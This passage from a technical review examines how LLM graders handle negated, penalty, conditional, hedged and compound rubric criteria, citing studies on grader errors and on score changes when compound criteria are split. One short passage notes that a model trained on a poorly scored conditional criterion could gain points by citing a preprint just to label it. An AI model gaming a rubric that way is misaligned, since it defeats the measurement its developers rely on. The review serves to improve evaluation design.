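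People agreed less about the negated requirements too. All three annotators gave the same answer for 70.2% of them, compared with 88.3% of the rest. The annotators always answered the affirmative question, so this gap does not show that negated wording confuses people. The comparison group also included easy questions, such as whether the picture contained a bench.

These graders are open-weight models with at most 38 billion parameters, and judging a picture differs from judging a text. Still, the results suggest an easy precaution for any grader, which is to ask it whether the forbidden thing is present and have a program reverse the answer.

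### When a reversed criterion should reverse the verdict

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether reversing HealthBench criteria would change a grader's verdicts. They took 1,000 conversations with responses from two small models, Gemma and Llama. For each conversation, another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote a criterion to mean the opposite, and the grader judged the same response against both versions. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's responses and 32.2% of those with Llama's.

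The grader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so we can't infer from these rates how current frontier graders would perform. There is also a logical problem, because reversing a criterion's meaning does not always reverse the correct verdict.

| The response | "Recommends antibiotics" | "Recommends against antibiotics" | "Does not recommend antibiotics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends them | Met | Not met | Not met |
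| Advises against them | Not met | Met | Met |
| Never mentions them | Not met | Not met | Met |

"Recommends" and "recommends against" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. "Recommends" and "does not recommend" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. When a criterion is rewritten in negative form, the verdict has to change only if the two versions are contradictories. Compound criteria are easy to negate incorrectly. The exact negation of "gives the dose and names a side effect" is "does not give the dose or does not name a side effect". If the rewritten criterion is "gives neither the dose nor a side effect", a response with only the dose fails both versions.

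The full results suggest that the difference between contraries and exact negations matters. The grader returned "not met" for both versions in 82.4% of Gemma's pairs and 64.7% of Llama's, and "met" for both in only 0.8% and 3.1%. Two contrary criteria can both be unmet, but they can't both be met. So if every reversal was a contrary, an unchanged verdict proves an error in only 0.8% of Gemma's pairs and 3.1% of Llama's. If every reversal was an exact negation, it proves an error in 83.2% and 67.8%. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the rewritten criteria had the intended opposite meaning, but that check would not rule out contraries.

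Their other experiment avoids the problem by keeping the criterion fixed. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it, and the same grader judged both. The grader judged both responses correctly in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs, and both incorrectly in 17.8%. It was right on about 59% of the satisfying responses and 60% of the violating ones, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. But a grader that does this badly with unaltered criteria will also fail a test with reversed ones, whether or not it has particular trouble with negation.

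Bagaria and colleagues also found that a classifier could often predict the grader's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the grader marked unmet. The grader could be biased against negative wording, or it could be grading correctly, since in HealthBench such words often describe faults that most responses may not have.

### Why models get polarity wrong

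To compare a negated statement with a text, a model has to work out whether the two are about the same thing and whether they agree. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, treat these as separate steps. Let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let *m* be 1 if the text and the claim describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Then

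*r* = *m* × *p*(text) × *p*(claim)

The claim is true if *r* is +1, false if it is −1, and undetermined if it is 0. If the text is "John did not visit the museum" and the claim is "John visited the museum", *r* is −1 and the claim is false. If both sentences are negated, the signs cancel, so *r* is +1 and the claim is true.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was almost always right when the two sentences described matching events, whichever sentence contained the "not". Mismatched events were harder, and four of the seven small models that Doan and colleagues tested scored below 60% on them. They often failed to recognize that the text neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

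A grader that marks a criterion as "not met" whenever the response doesn't address it will misgrade some prohibitions. If a response never mentions antibiotics, the grader will correctly mark "recommends antibiotics" as not met. But it will also mark "does not recommend antibiotics" as not met, even though a response that never mentions antibiotics meets that criterion.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models complete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a …". The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the affirmative sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In at least 95% of the pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, adding the negation shifted the model's preference in the right direction, but often not far enough.

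Zhou and colleagues traced much of the failure to attention modules in the later layers. Attention modules carry information between words. The later ones promoted words that usually go together, such as "fly" and "bird", which counteracted the negation that earlier layers had processed. When they disabled these later modules, accuracy on negated sentences rose by 8 to 21 points.

Newer models still have this problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and then on negated versions, such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the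 rate fell from 61% for the 4-billion-parameter version to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Inside four of the open-weight models, Yoon and colleagues found that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens another of the same type, such as "Paris" in place of "Madrid". The model still gives the original answer if that answer had enough support. A grader could fail in the same way when a response strongly suggests one verdict but a "not" in the criterion requires the other, although nobody has traced a grader's mistakes to this mechanism.

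Graders do much better than these tests suggest. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in half of the negated questions, but as a grader in the Korean study it contradicted itself on 7.3% of the constructed cases when the criteria were in English. A grader doesn't have to think of an alternative answer, and it is given the relevant text.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran for reference, did better still. It gave contradictory verdicts on 3.5% of the affirmative and negated pairs in Korean and none in English. For the conditional and exception pairs, the rates were 0% in Korean and 2.2% in English. The improvement may come from the stronger model or from its ability to reason before answering, since the other models had reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. It also returned no usable verdict in 9.5% of cases, mostly because it ran out of space, and those cases may have been harder than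 average.

Most of this research concerns "not" and a few similar words, but a criterion can also express negation with "unsafe", "without" or "no longer". In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) found that BERT, a small, old language model, answered 45% to 47% of questions correctly for every kind of negation. Further training on words with negative prefixes and suffixes raised its overall score by 3.3 points, while the same amount of training on single words such as "not" raised it by 1.5 points. Nobody appears to have made this comparison with AI graders.

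A grader can misjudge a criterion containing "not" without making a polarity error. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), one criterion required a statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow "should not be overridden". The response concluded that overriding it could be justified, and GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model rated the response so differently that the training program dropped it. General leniency is enough to explain GPT-4o-mini's rating, without assuming that it missed the "not", because it gave the higher rating to 99.6% of all the responses dropped in these runs.

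### Explaining penalty items to graders

Besides the smoking example, the HealthBench passage on penalty items, which *RubricHub* reuses, includes the item "Is overly verbose", for which a concise response should get "false". The *LexRubric* prompt has a similar rule and examples, but then explains the principle again at length and ends with a sentence that identifies the item as a penalty item or an ordinary one. The HealthBench template that Plesner and colleagues print has no such sentence, so the grader has to infer from an item's wording whether it describes a fault.

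Some developers avoid the words "true" and "met". In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), penalty items have their own prompt, which calls them pitfalls. The grader answers PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT, and a program converts PRESENT into 0 and NOT_PRESENT into 1, so the grader doesn't have to make the final reversal from a pitfall being present to a low score. These labels are less natural for omissions. If a response leaves out a required warning, the grader must answer PRESENT because the warning is absent.

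Another option is to reword each penalty item so that satisfying it is good, which a prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) has a model do. "Fails to mention the recommended dose range" becomes "Mentions the recommended dose range", and an item about recommending an unsafe treatment becomes a prohibition. The prompt forbids double negatives, a rule that the Korean study's results support. Items with several parts need more care. The exact negation of "recommends an antibiotic and omits the side effects" is "does not recommend an antibiotic, or gives the side effects". If the model negates each part and keeps the "and", the new criterion is stricter than the old one.

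Rewriting a reward as a penalty also affects the score. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) treats rewarding a behavior and penalizing its absence as the same thing in its guidelines for comparing rubrics. Both test the same feature of a response, but the HealthBench formula counts only positive points in the denominator. Suppose a response earns all 10 points available from the other criteria but omits the dose range. If mentioning the range is worth 5 points, the score is 10/15, or 0.67. If failing to mention it costs 5 points, the score is 5/10, or 0.5.

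A rule written for prohibitions can cause mistakes on penalty items. Another prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* has the grader mark a prohibition as satisfied only if the forbidden element is absent. That is correct for "does not recommend antibiotics". But if the rubric also contains the penalty item "recommends antibiotics", a grader might treat recommending antibiotics as the forbidden element, find that the response doesn't do it, and wrongly mark the item as satisfied. A prompt that covers both kinds of item has to distinguish them.

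A response can also mention a fault without committing it. If it warns that some websites wrongly recommend doubling the dose, it contains the words of the penalty item "recommends doubling the dose" without making that recommendation. The grading instructions in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) therefore require the grader to distinguish endorsing a claim from quoting and rejecting it.

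Validation studies tend to combine penalty items with other criteria, so it is hard to tell how often graders get penalty items wrong. *LexRubric* reports that the grader agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items, but gives no separate figure for items with negative points. An overall figure can hide a serious problem with penalty items. In the research benchmark used for the LLM council, 415 of the 3,934 criteria (about 11%) carry negative weights. A grader that got one in five of these wrong and made no other mistakes would still be right on almost 98% of all criteria.

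A useful test would also report false passes and false fails separately, since plain accuracy misleads when few responses have the fault.

Developers could get a rough estimate without human labels by giving the grader each penalty item and its exact negation in separate calls. Two identical verdicts would reveal an error, as in the test with the wooden bench. The method would miss cases where both verdicts are wrong. For a good response that does not recommend antibiotics, a grader might return "met" for "recommends antibiotics" because the response is good, then return "not met" for "does not recommend antibiotics" because it misreads the "not".

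## Conditional and hedged requirements

The criterion "If the user mentions chest pain, advises emergency care" requires nothing of a response to a user who mentions only a sprained ankle. A grader has to decide whether the user mentions chest pain and whether the response advises emergency care.

| | Advises emergency care | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| User mentions chest pain | Met | Not met |
| User does not mention it | Met (vacuously) | Met (vacuously) |
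| Unclear | Met | Depends on the condition |

It is unclear whether a user who writes "my chest feels tight on the stairs" is reporting pain. A response that advises emergency care meets the criterion either way, so the grader has to decide whether tightness counts as pain only when the advice is missing. Some prompts have a rule for such cases. A German prompt for grading student answers, printed in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), requires the stricter reading and the verdict "false" when in doubt. Under that rule, the response without the advice loses the point.

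In logic, "unless" means "if not", so "recommends ibuprofen unless the user has a stomach ulcer" requires the recommendation only when the user has no ulcer. A response that recommends ibuprofen to a user with an ulcer therefore also meets the criterion. The criterion's writer almost certainly wanted to forbid this, and should add a separate prohibition.

"Where applicable" leaves the condition unstated. For "gives the dose for children, where applicable", the grader must decide when a children's dose is relevant. Some developers make this decision a separate step. In *PReMISE* (2026), a model first judges whether a response to the prompt could succeed or fail on a rubric item at all. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models keep to constraints over a conversation, has models check whether a constraint suits the type of output a task requires. A separate step lets developers measure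 mistakes about applicability directly.

### Three ways to score an untriggered condition

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Two are conditional, one on chest pain and one on pregnancy, and the user mentions neither. The response meets six of the other eight.

| An untriggered criterion is | Score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as met | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.20 to 1 |
| Dropped from the total | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0 to 1 |
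| Counted as unmet | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0 to 0.80 |

Counting the two criteria as met follows the logic of "if" but gives every response two points regardless of what it says. If they count as unmet, a perfect response scores only 0.80. All three conventions rank responses to this user in the same order, because the condition depends only on what the user wrote.

The order can change when the condition depends on the response. Suppose one of ten criteria is "if the report cites preprints, it labels them", and three reports each meet six of the other nine.

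| Report | Counted as met | Dropped | Counted as unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites preprints and labels them | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cites no preprints | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Cites preprints without labels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A criterion such as "if the report cites preprints, it labels them" doesn't apply to a report with no preprints. If the grader counts it as unmet anyway, that report scores the same as one that cites preprints without labeling them. A model trained on that score could gain a point by citing a preprint just to label it. When a criterion doesn't apply, it seems best to drop it if its condition is about the user and to count it as met if the response controls the condition.

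The grading software by Rao and Callison-Burch drops any criterion with the verdict "cannot assess" unless the developer chooses another setting, such as partial credit or failure. If every criterion is dropped, the score is 0, the same as for a response that fails everything. The printed prompt allows "cannot assess" only for missing evidence, such as a lost attachment, so a grader that follows it would still have to mark a conditional criterion as met or unmet when its condition doesn't apply. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering, also drops items from the total, but only when the grader is unavailable or its reply is unreadable.

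Conditional penalty items need the opposite treatment and should count as unmet when the condition is false. Read as a logical conditional, the −5 point item "if the user mentions chest pain, fails to advise emergency care" is vacuously met whenever the user doesn't mention chest pain, so every such response would lose 5 points. The author must mean "the user mentions chest pain and the response fails to advise emergency care", which is unmet in those cases.

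### Demanding too much and excusing too much

A grader gives a false fail when it enforces a conditional criterion whose condition wasn't triggered. In the ten-criterion example, a grader that did this for both conditional criteria would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.60. A scoring rule that counts untriggered criteria as unmet also gives 0.60, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the grader or the rule lowered it.

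GPT-5.4 often made this mistake on coding logs in the study by Peng and colleagues. Prompts may contribute to it. An example in *LexRubric* gives the verdict "false" because a fault is absent, "so this criterion was not triggered". That verdict is right for a penalty item, but a grader could wrongly give it for an ordinary conditional whose condition was not met. The verification prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has rules for "every", "only" and prohibitions, but none for an "if" whose condition is not met. Two templates in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* also have no rule for this case.

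The opposite mistake is to decide wrongly that a condition does not apply. Suppose the user with the tight chest does have chest pain in the sense the author intended, and the response doesn't advise emergency care. A grader that overlooks the symptom gives a false pass. The score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 if untriggered criteria count as met, and from 0.67 to 0.75 if they are left out of the score.

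The closest measurement of this second mistake comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who had Gemini 3 Flash rate how specific the advice was in 100 constructed chatbot conversations. The reference labels marked nine as "not applicable", for instance because the user only wanted a definition. Gemini chose "not applicable" 16 times, was wrong in ten of them, and missed three of the nine real cases. The published counts imply that five of the ten wrongly excused responses were labeled "somewhat vague" and the other five "moderately specific", so some of them should have received a low rating. This result covers one grader and one criterion, and the criterion used a rating scale instead of the word "if".

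No study in this literature appears to report false passes and false fails separately for cases where the condition holds and cases where it doesn't. RubricEval found similar accuracy on conditional and inclusion criteria, but a grader can ignore "if" and still have high average accuracy. When the condition holds in 90% of test cases, ignoring the "if" can cause errors in at most 10% of them. Graders in the Korean study also often contradicted themselves when the same condition was written as an "if" and as an exception.

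### Hedges in the criterion

Words like "ideally" and "where appropriate" leave the grader to decide what a criterion requires. For example, a response about a cough may recommend no follow-up visit when the criterion is "should ideally recommend a follow-up visit". The verdict is "not met" if "ideally" means that the requirement is less important, but no response can fail if it means that the recommendation is optional. An author who means that the requirement is less important can write "recommends a follow-up visit" and give the criterion fewer points.

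Suppose the criterion is "recommends a follow-up visit where appropriate" and a response about a week-old cough doesn't recommend one. One grader may judge that the cough needs no visit and return "met", while another judges that it does and returns "not met". They differ only on the medical question. Rewriting the criterion as "If the cough has lasted more than three weeks, recommends a visit" makes the threshold explicit.

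Graders seem to agree more about what a response contains than about how much it matters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. Even when two models preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (excluding two models that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses). Agreement was lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy, at 64.2%, where chance would give about 50%. They also list whether a response is "appropriately cautious" among the judgments that may have no single correct answer. These findings support asking graders about observable features and fixing the threshold in advance, although the models compared responses instead of applying criteria.

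### Hedges in the response

Suppose the criterion is "states that statins reduce the risk of a heart attack", and the response says that statins "may reduce" it. The verdict is "not met", because "may" leaves open the possibility that they don't. The table compares this criterion with two others that an author might confuse with it.

| The response says | "States that statins reduce the risk" | "States that statins may reduce the risk" | "Presents the benefit as uncertain" |
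|---|---|---|---|
| Statins reduce the risk | Met | Met | Not met |
| Statins may reduce the risk | Not met | Met | Met |
| I'm not sure, but statins reduce the risk | Arguable | Met | Met |

In logic, "reduces" entails "may reduce", so a confident response meets the middle criterion. But someone who wrote "may" in the criterion because the evidence was weak would want that response to fail. Peng and colleagues had their annotators fail a response that omits a required qualifier, which fits that intention. Wording the criterion as "presents the benefit as uncertain" avoids the problem.

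The third response gives the right answer but expresses doubt about it. That doubt shouldn't matter if the criterion tests whether the answer is correct, but it may matter a good deal if the criterion requires the response to commit to an answer. Graders can go wrong by crediting "may reduce" as "reduces" or by failing a correct answer because it is hedged.

### How graders treated hedged answers in 2024

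The main experiment on hedged answers comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (October 2024). It used 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote to factual questions, each of which people had marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o rewrote every answer twice, once to express certainty ("I am confident that") and once to express uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but"), and people corrected the results. Five AI graders then judged each version against a reference answer.

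The table shows error rates in percent on GPT-4's answers, 844 of them correct and 156 incorrect. Each cell lists the plain version first and the uncertain one second.

| Grader | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0 → 52.2 | 53.2 → 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.2 → 8.2 | 32.1 → 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.4 → 22.6 | 14.7 → 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.5 → 11.5 | 8.3 → 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.3 → 26.3 | 17.9 → 11.4 |

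Four of the five graders failed more answers when the answers were hedged, whether or not they were correct. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, became slightly more lenient. With hedging, GPT-4o wrongly failed about 160 more answers and wrongly passed about ten fewer. The effect was smaller on the Bing chatbot's correct answers, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. Expressions of certainty had little effect on GPT-4o.

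Nine people judged 100 of the answers, three for each version. They were right on 87.3% of the plain answers, 87.3% of the confident ones and 87.0% of the uncertain ones, so the hedges hardly affected them.

Hedges could also reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers alone. Different prompts reduced the problem in the study's main tests but did not remove it.

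These results show that graders penalized honest uncertainty, but not whether they over-credit hedged answers, because the task was to judge correctness and a hedge could never make a correct answer wrong. Some hedges were also strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a grader might reasonably doubt that it answered the question.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the graders that developers use now. Two later studies found the same bias in related tasks. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven open-weight models scored answers to job interview questions, and all seven gave lower average scores to the hedged versions. The gap ranged from 0.41 to 1.30 points, and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, had the widest. An interviewer may have good reason to value confidence, though, and the hedging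 sometimes changed what an answer claimed. One hedged answer said that Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time grows, is "mainly" about the worst case. That is arguably more accurate than the confident version, which left out "mainly".

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which learn from human preferences to give a response a single score. It compared answers phrased as "The answer is …" with answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. On average, hedging the correct answer made the models 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led a standard benchmark of reward models, scored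 a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually preferred the direct one, although one model favored the hedged version on one dataset. Fein and colleagues almost eliminated the penalty for hedging by finding and removing the direction in a model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers. This requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be done when the grader is a closed model.

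The bias against hedging may come from human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters in preference datasets mark down expressions of uncertainty. The people in the 2024 experiment did not, but they had a reference answer and were judging correctness rather than choosing the response they preferred. A precise criterion may also keep an AI grader from penalizing hedges, though GPT-4o penalized them even with the reference answer.

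There is some evidence of leniency toward vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models' and people's preferences diverge when responses lack specificity. In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash rated 17 of 22 "somewhat vague" responses as at least moderately specific. A hedged answer such as "statins may reduce the risk" is a related but different case, because it is quite specific but makes a weaker claim than the criterion requires.

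### From "might" to "probably"

No published study appears to have tested graders on a response that says "may reduce" when the criterion is something like "states that statins reduce the risk". The reason to expect false passes in such cases comes from entailment tests. In the most relevant one, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), Hasan, Greff and Grissom gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "might", "probably" and "must". In one question, the model is told that a man might be at a party and is asked whether he is probably there. The right answer is "no", since a possible event may be unlikely.

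The benchmark has 14,320 prompts covering ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. Across all models, accuracy was 74.3% on the valid step from "probably" to "might". On two invalid steps, it was 68.3% from "probably" to "certain" and 44.7% from "might" to "probably", the latter below the 50% expected from guessing.

If we treat the first sentence as a response and the conclusion as a criterion, accepting an invalid inference is a false pass and rejecting a valid one is a false fail. The table gives both error rates in percent for questions without negation, which most resemble grading.

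| Model | Valid inferences rejected | Invalid inferences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.9 | 11.3 |

The models did not all err in the same direction. Sonnet 4.6 was lenient, while GPT-5.4-mini was strict. On the step from "might" to "probably", 12 models leaned toward "yes" and 17 toward "no", regardless of the right answer.

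One of the invalid inferences is to conclude that two events will probably both happen because each is probable. This fallacy doesn't involve strengthening a hedge, and Hasan and colleagues report its results separately, so the rates for the other two patterns can be roughly estimated. Sonnet 4.6 accepted an estimated 40% to 50% of the inferences from "might" to "probably" or from "probably" to "certain", and Opus 4.7 accepted an estimated 20% to 25%. A grader with Sonnet's rate would often credit a response with a stronger claim than it makes.

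Hasan and colleagues also scored each model by whichever was lower, its accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" or on those with the answer "no". Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. However, many of the models were very small, and some of the questions were confusing. Average accuracy was only 29.2% on questions beginning "Does it not follow that", which many people would take as an invitation to agree. On the questions without negation, ten models scored above 50% by the same measure.

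Graders may do better than these models did. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, whereas grading prompts often require an explanation before the verdict. A rubric also usually states the required claim, so the grader can compare "may reduce" with "reduce" directly. To test this, a developer could take responses that meet a criterion, weaken "reduces" to "may reduce", and count how often the verdict changes. Adding "I'm not sure, but" to the same responses would measure the opposite error.

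A hedge is also a poor guide to the confidence of the model that wrote it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) covers 13 models and 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more responses to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. They then used the average confidence behind each hedge to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on the same dataset but 0.26 on a different one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that sees only the text therefore can't reliably tell whether "perhaps" reflects real doubt. It can check whether a response calls a benefit uncertain, but to apply a criterion such as "expresses an appropriate level of confidence", it also needs to know how strong the evidence is.

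## How compound criteria change scores

A compound criterion can change a score even when the grader makes every judgment correctly. Suppose a rubric item about meningitis is worth 6 points and lists three warning signs: a stiff neck, a rash and confusion. The rubric writer can require all three, require at least one, or write a separate 2-point item for each.

| Signs the response mentions | "All of" | "At least one of" | Three separate items |
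|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Two | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A response that mentions only one of the three signs scores 0 if the item says "all of", 6 if it says "at least one of", and 2 if the item is split into one item per sign. The grader has applied the criteria correctly in each case. Splitting changes the scores only of responses that mention one or two signs. They gain points if the original item said "all of" and lose points if it said "at least one of".

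Splitting a penalty item has the opposite effect on the score from splitting an item that awards points. Suppose a 6-point penalty item lists three faults, and the response contains one of them. The response loses nothing under "all of", 6 points under "at least one of", and 2 points if each fault is a separate 2-point item. Splitting an "at least one of" penalty therefore raises this response's score by 4 points, and splitting an "all of" penalty lowers it by 2.

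### Grading the same responses twice

In September 2026, Dixit and Hosseini measured this effect on three medical benchmarks: HealthBench Professional, LiveMedBench and MentalHealthBench. They replaced each compound criterion worth *P* points with *N* criteria worth *P*/*N* points each. They kept the responses and the rest of the rubric unchanged and had the same grader judge everything again.

Under the scoring rule, splitting "at least one of" criteria should lower scores, and splitting "all of" criteria should raise them. Both happened on HealthBench Professional. In conversations with at least one split criterion, splitting "at least one of" lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, and splitting "all of" raised them by 18.9. If the grader had simply been more lenient the second time, or more lenient toward short criteria, scores would have risen after both kinds of split (for items that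 award points).

These opposite changes rule out a general shift in leniency, but not mistakes that depend on the wording. The same pattern would appear if the grader had wrongly passed some "at least one of" criteria and wrongly failed some "all of" criteria, then judged the separate parts correctly. But the counts for individual parts suggest that the scoring rule caused much of the change. In 52 of the 219 "at least one of" criteria that the software could split, the response met exactly one part. Those responses got full credit before the split and only a fraction of it afterward, even though the grader's judgment of them had not changed.

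The size of the change still depended on the grader's verdicts. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's responses by 8.4 points when the model graded itself and by 15.9 when GPT-5.4 graded the same responses. The rubric and the arithmetic were identical, so the 7.5-point gap must come from differences in the two graders' verdicts.

The changes were smaller when averaged over the whole benchmark, because many conversations have no compound criterion. Scores fell by 3.1 to 6.0 points for "at least one of" and rose by 2.7 points for "all of". Dixit and Hosseini also compared six models on 512 conversations, using the same grader for all six in each comparison. Splitting every compound criterion lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 points with another.

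The six models stayed in the same order under both graders because splitting compound criteria changed their scores by similar amounts. Only nearly tied models were at risk of changing places. Adding a seventh model left 313 shared conversations, and on those, two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. Compound criteria therefore matter little for choosing between models with clearly different scores, but they matter more when a developer has to reach a fixed score or when someone compares percentages from two benchmarks.

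### Penalties and the other two benchmarks

On MentalHealthBench, splitting compound criteria mostly raised scores. Under one grader, all four models gained 0.5 to 1.4 points. Under the other, three models gained 0.2 to 1.8 points and the fourth model's score barely changed. Scores rose rather than fell because penalties make up 53% of the "at least one of" criteria on MentalHealthBench, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. The evidence for this rise is weaker than for the fall on HealthBench Professional, because only three of the eight confidence intervals exclude zero. The models' ranking again stayed the same.

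Scores on LiveMedBench moved in the same directions as on HealthBench Professional, but the changes were tiny. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered the average score by at most about half a point. Responses met exactly one part of only 9.5% to 11.4% of these criteria, compared with 23.7% on HealthBench Professional, so fewer items could change value. Penalties also make up 45% of these LiveMedBench criteria, and the gains from splitting them would offset some of the losses.

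### How common compound criteria are

Dixit and Hosseini looked for flaws in rubrics using RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric faults that researchers at the company Snorkel AI and elsewhere released in April 2026. The original version lists eight faults. Four concern a single criterion, which may be subjective, join several requirements ("non-atomic"), give no basis for checking a factual claim ("ungrounded"), or require something that the task does not ("misaligned or rigid"). The other four concern the whole rubric, which may omit a requirement, be easy to game, fail to separate good responses from bad ones, or count the same thing twice. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that lists nine faults, including point values that do not match the importance of the criteria.

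GPT-5.4 labeled 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as non-atomic. Across five models, the figure ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and a majority of the five agreed on 11.3%. On LiveMedBench, which doesn't mark its lists with stock phrases, estimates vary even more:

| Method | Share of LiveMedBench criteria it counts as compound |
|---|---|
| Search for joining words such as "and" or "or" | 58.9% |
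| Rule-based splitting program | 25.8% |
| Splitting program, corrected for false alarms | about 7–19% |
| RIFT with Qwen3.8 27B | 15.9% |
| RIFT with GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.6% |
| RIFT with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.8% |

The first two rows cover all 16,702 criteria, and the others cover a sample of 903. Searching for joining words overcounts compound criteria because "and" often joins words inside a single requirement. For example, a physician may consider "nausea and vomiting" one symptom complex. The splitting program uses stricter rules and skips hedged phrases and nested lists. The corrected range is wide because the two models that audited a sample of the program's splits disagreed, with one approving 27% and the other 73%. The correction removes criteria wrongly counted as compound but does not add those the program missed, so the true share could be higher.

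The models may also define the fault differently. RIFT calls a criterion non-atomic when joining several requirements prevents consistent partial credit or makes the scoring unclear. A criterion that says "at least one of the following" has several parts, but its scoring is clear. On MentalHealthBench, GLM-5.3 Flash labeled only 42 of the 643 criteria with such phrases as non-atomic. Yet when Dixit and Hosseini asked the same model whether a sample of these criteria joined separately scorable requirements, and whether the split versions restated them faithfully, it approved 91%, so its judgment seems to depend as much on the wording of the request as on the criterion.

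Models are also unreliable at diagnosing faults in rubrics in general. Aich and colleagues introduced faults into 60 expert-written rubrics, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each version. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the rubrics that had no added fault. A simple statistical classifier was right 75.0% of the time, but it had the advantage of using measurements of how each faulty rubric differed from its original.

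Merging criteria can even make a rubric look better. In the same experiment, merging raised the criteria's average relevance to the task's goals, since a criterion that includes more requirements relates to more of those goals. A developer who selected rubrics by that measure would favor compound criteria.

### When splitting would change the meaning

Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark authors to write compound requirements as separate items and divide the points among them. They concede that an author may have intended "all of" or "at least one of", and that clinicians would have to judge which scoring is better.

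If the criterion "recommends acetaminophen and warns against combining it with other products that contain it" is split into two items, a response with only the recommendation gets half the points. That advice may be worse than none, because someone already taking a cold remedy that contains acetaminophen could overdose. Splitting can also distort an "or". If a referral to either a doctor or a pharmacist is enough, separate items give half credit for naming one and full credit only for naming both.

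Dividing the points equally assumes that the parts are equally important. A rubric's author can choose unequal points instead, but even experts may not always get these right. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more points to criteria that a panel of expert roles played by GPT-5.5 judged less essential. Because a model made these judgments, the finding is a reason to check the points but doesn't prove that the experts were wrong.

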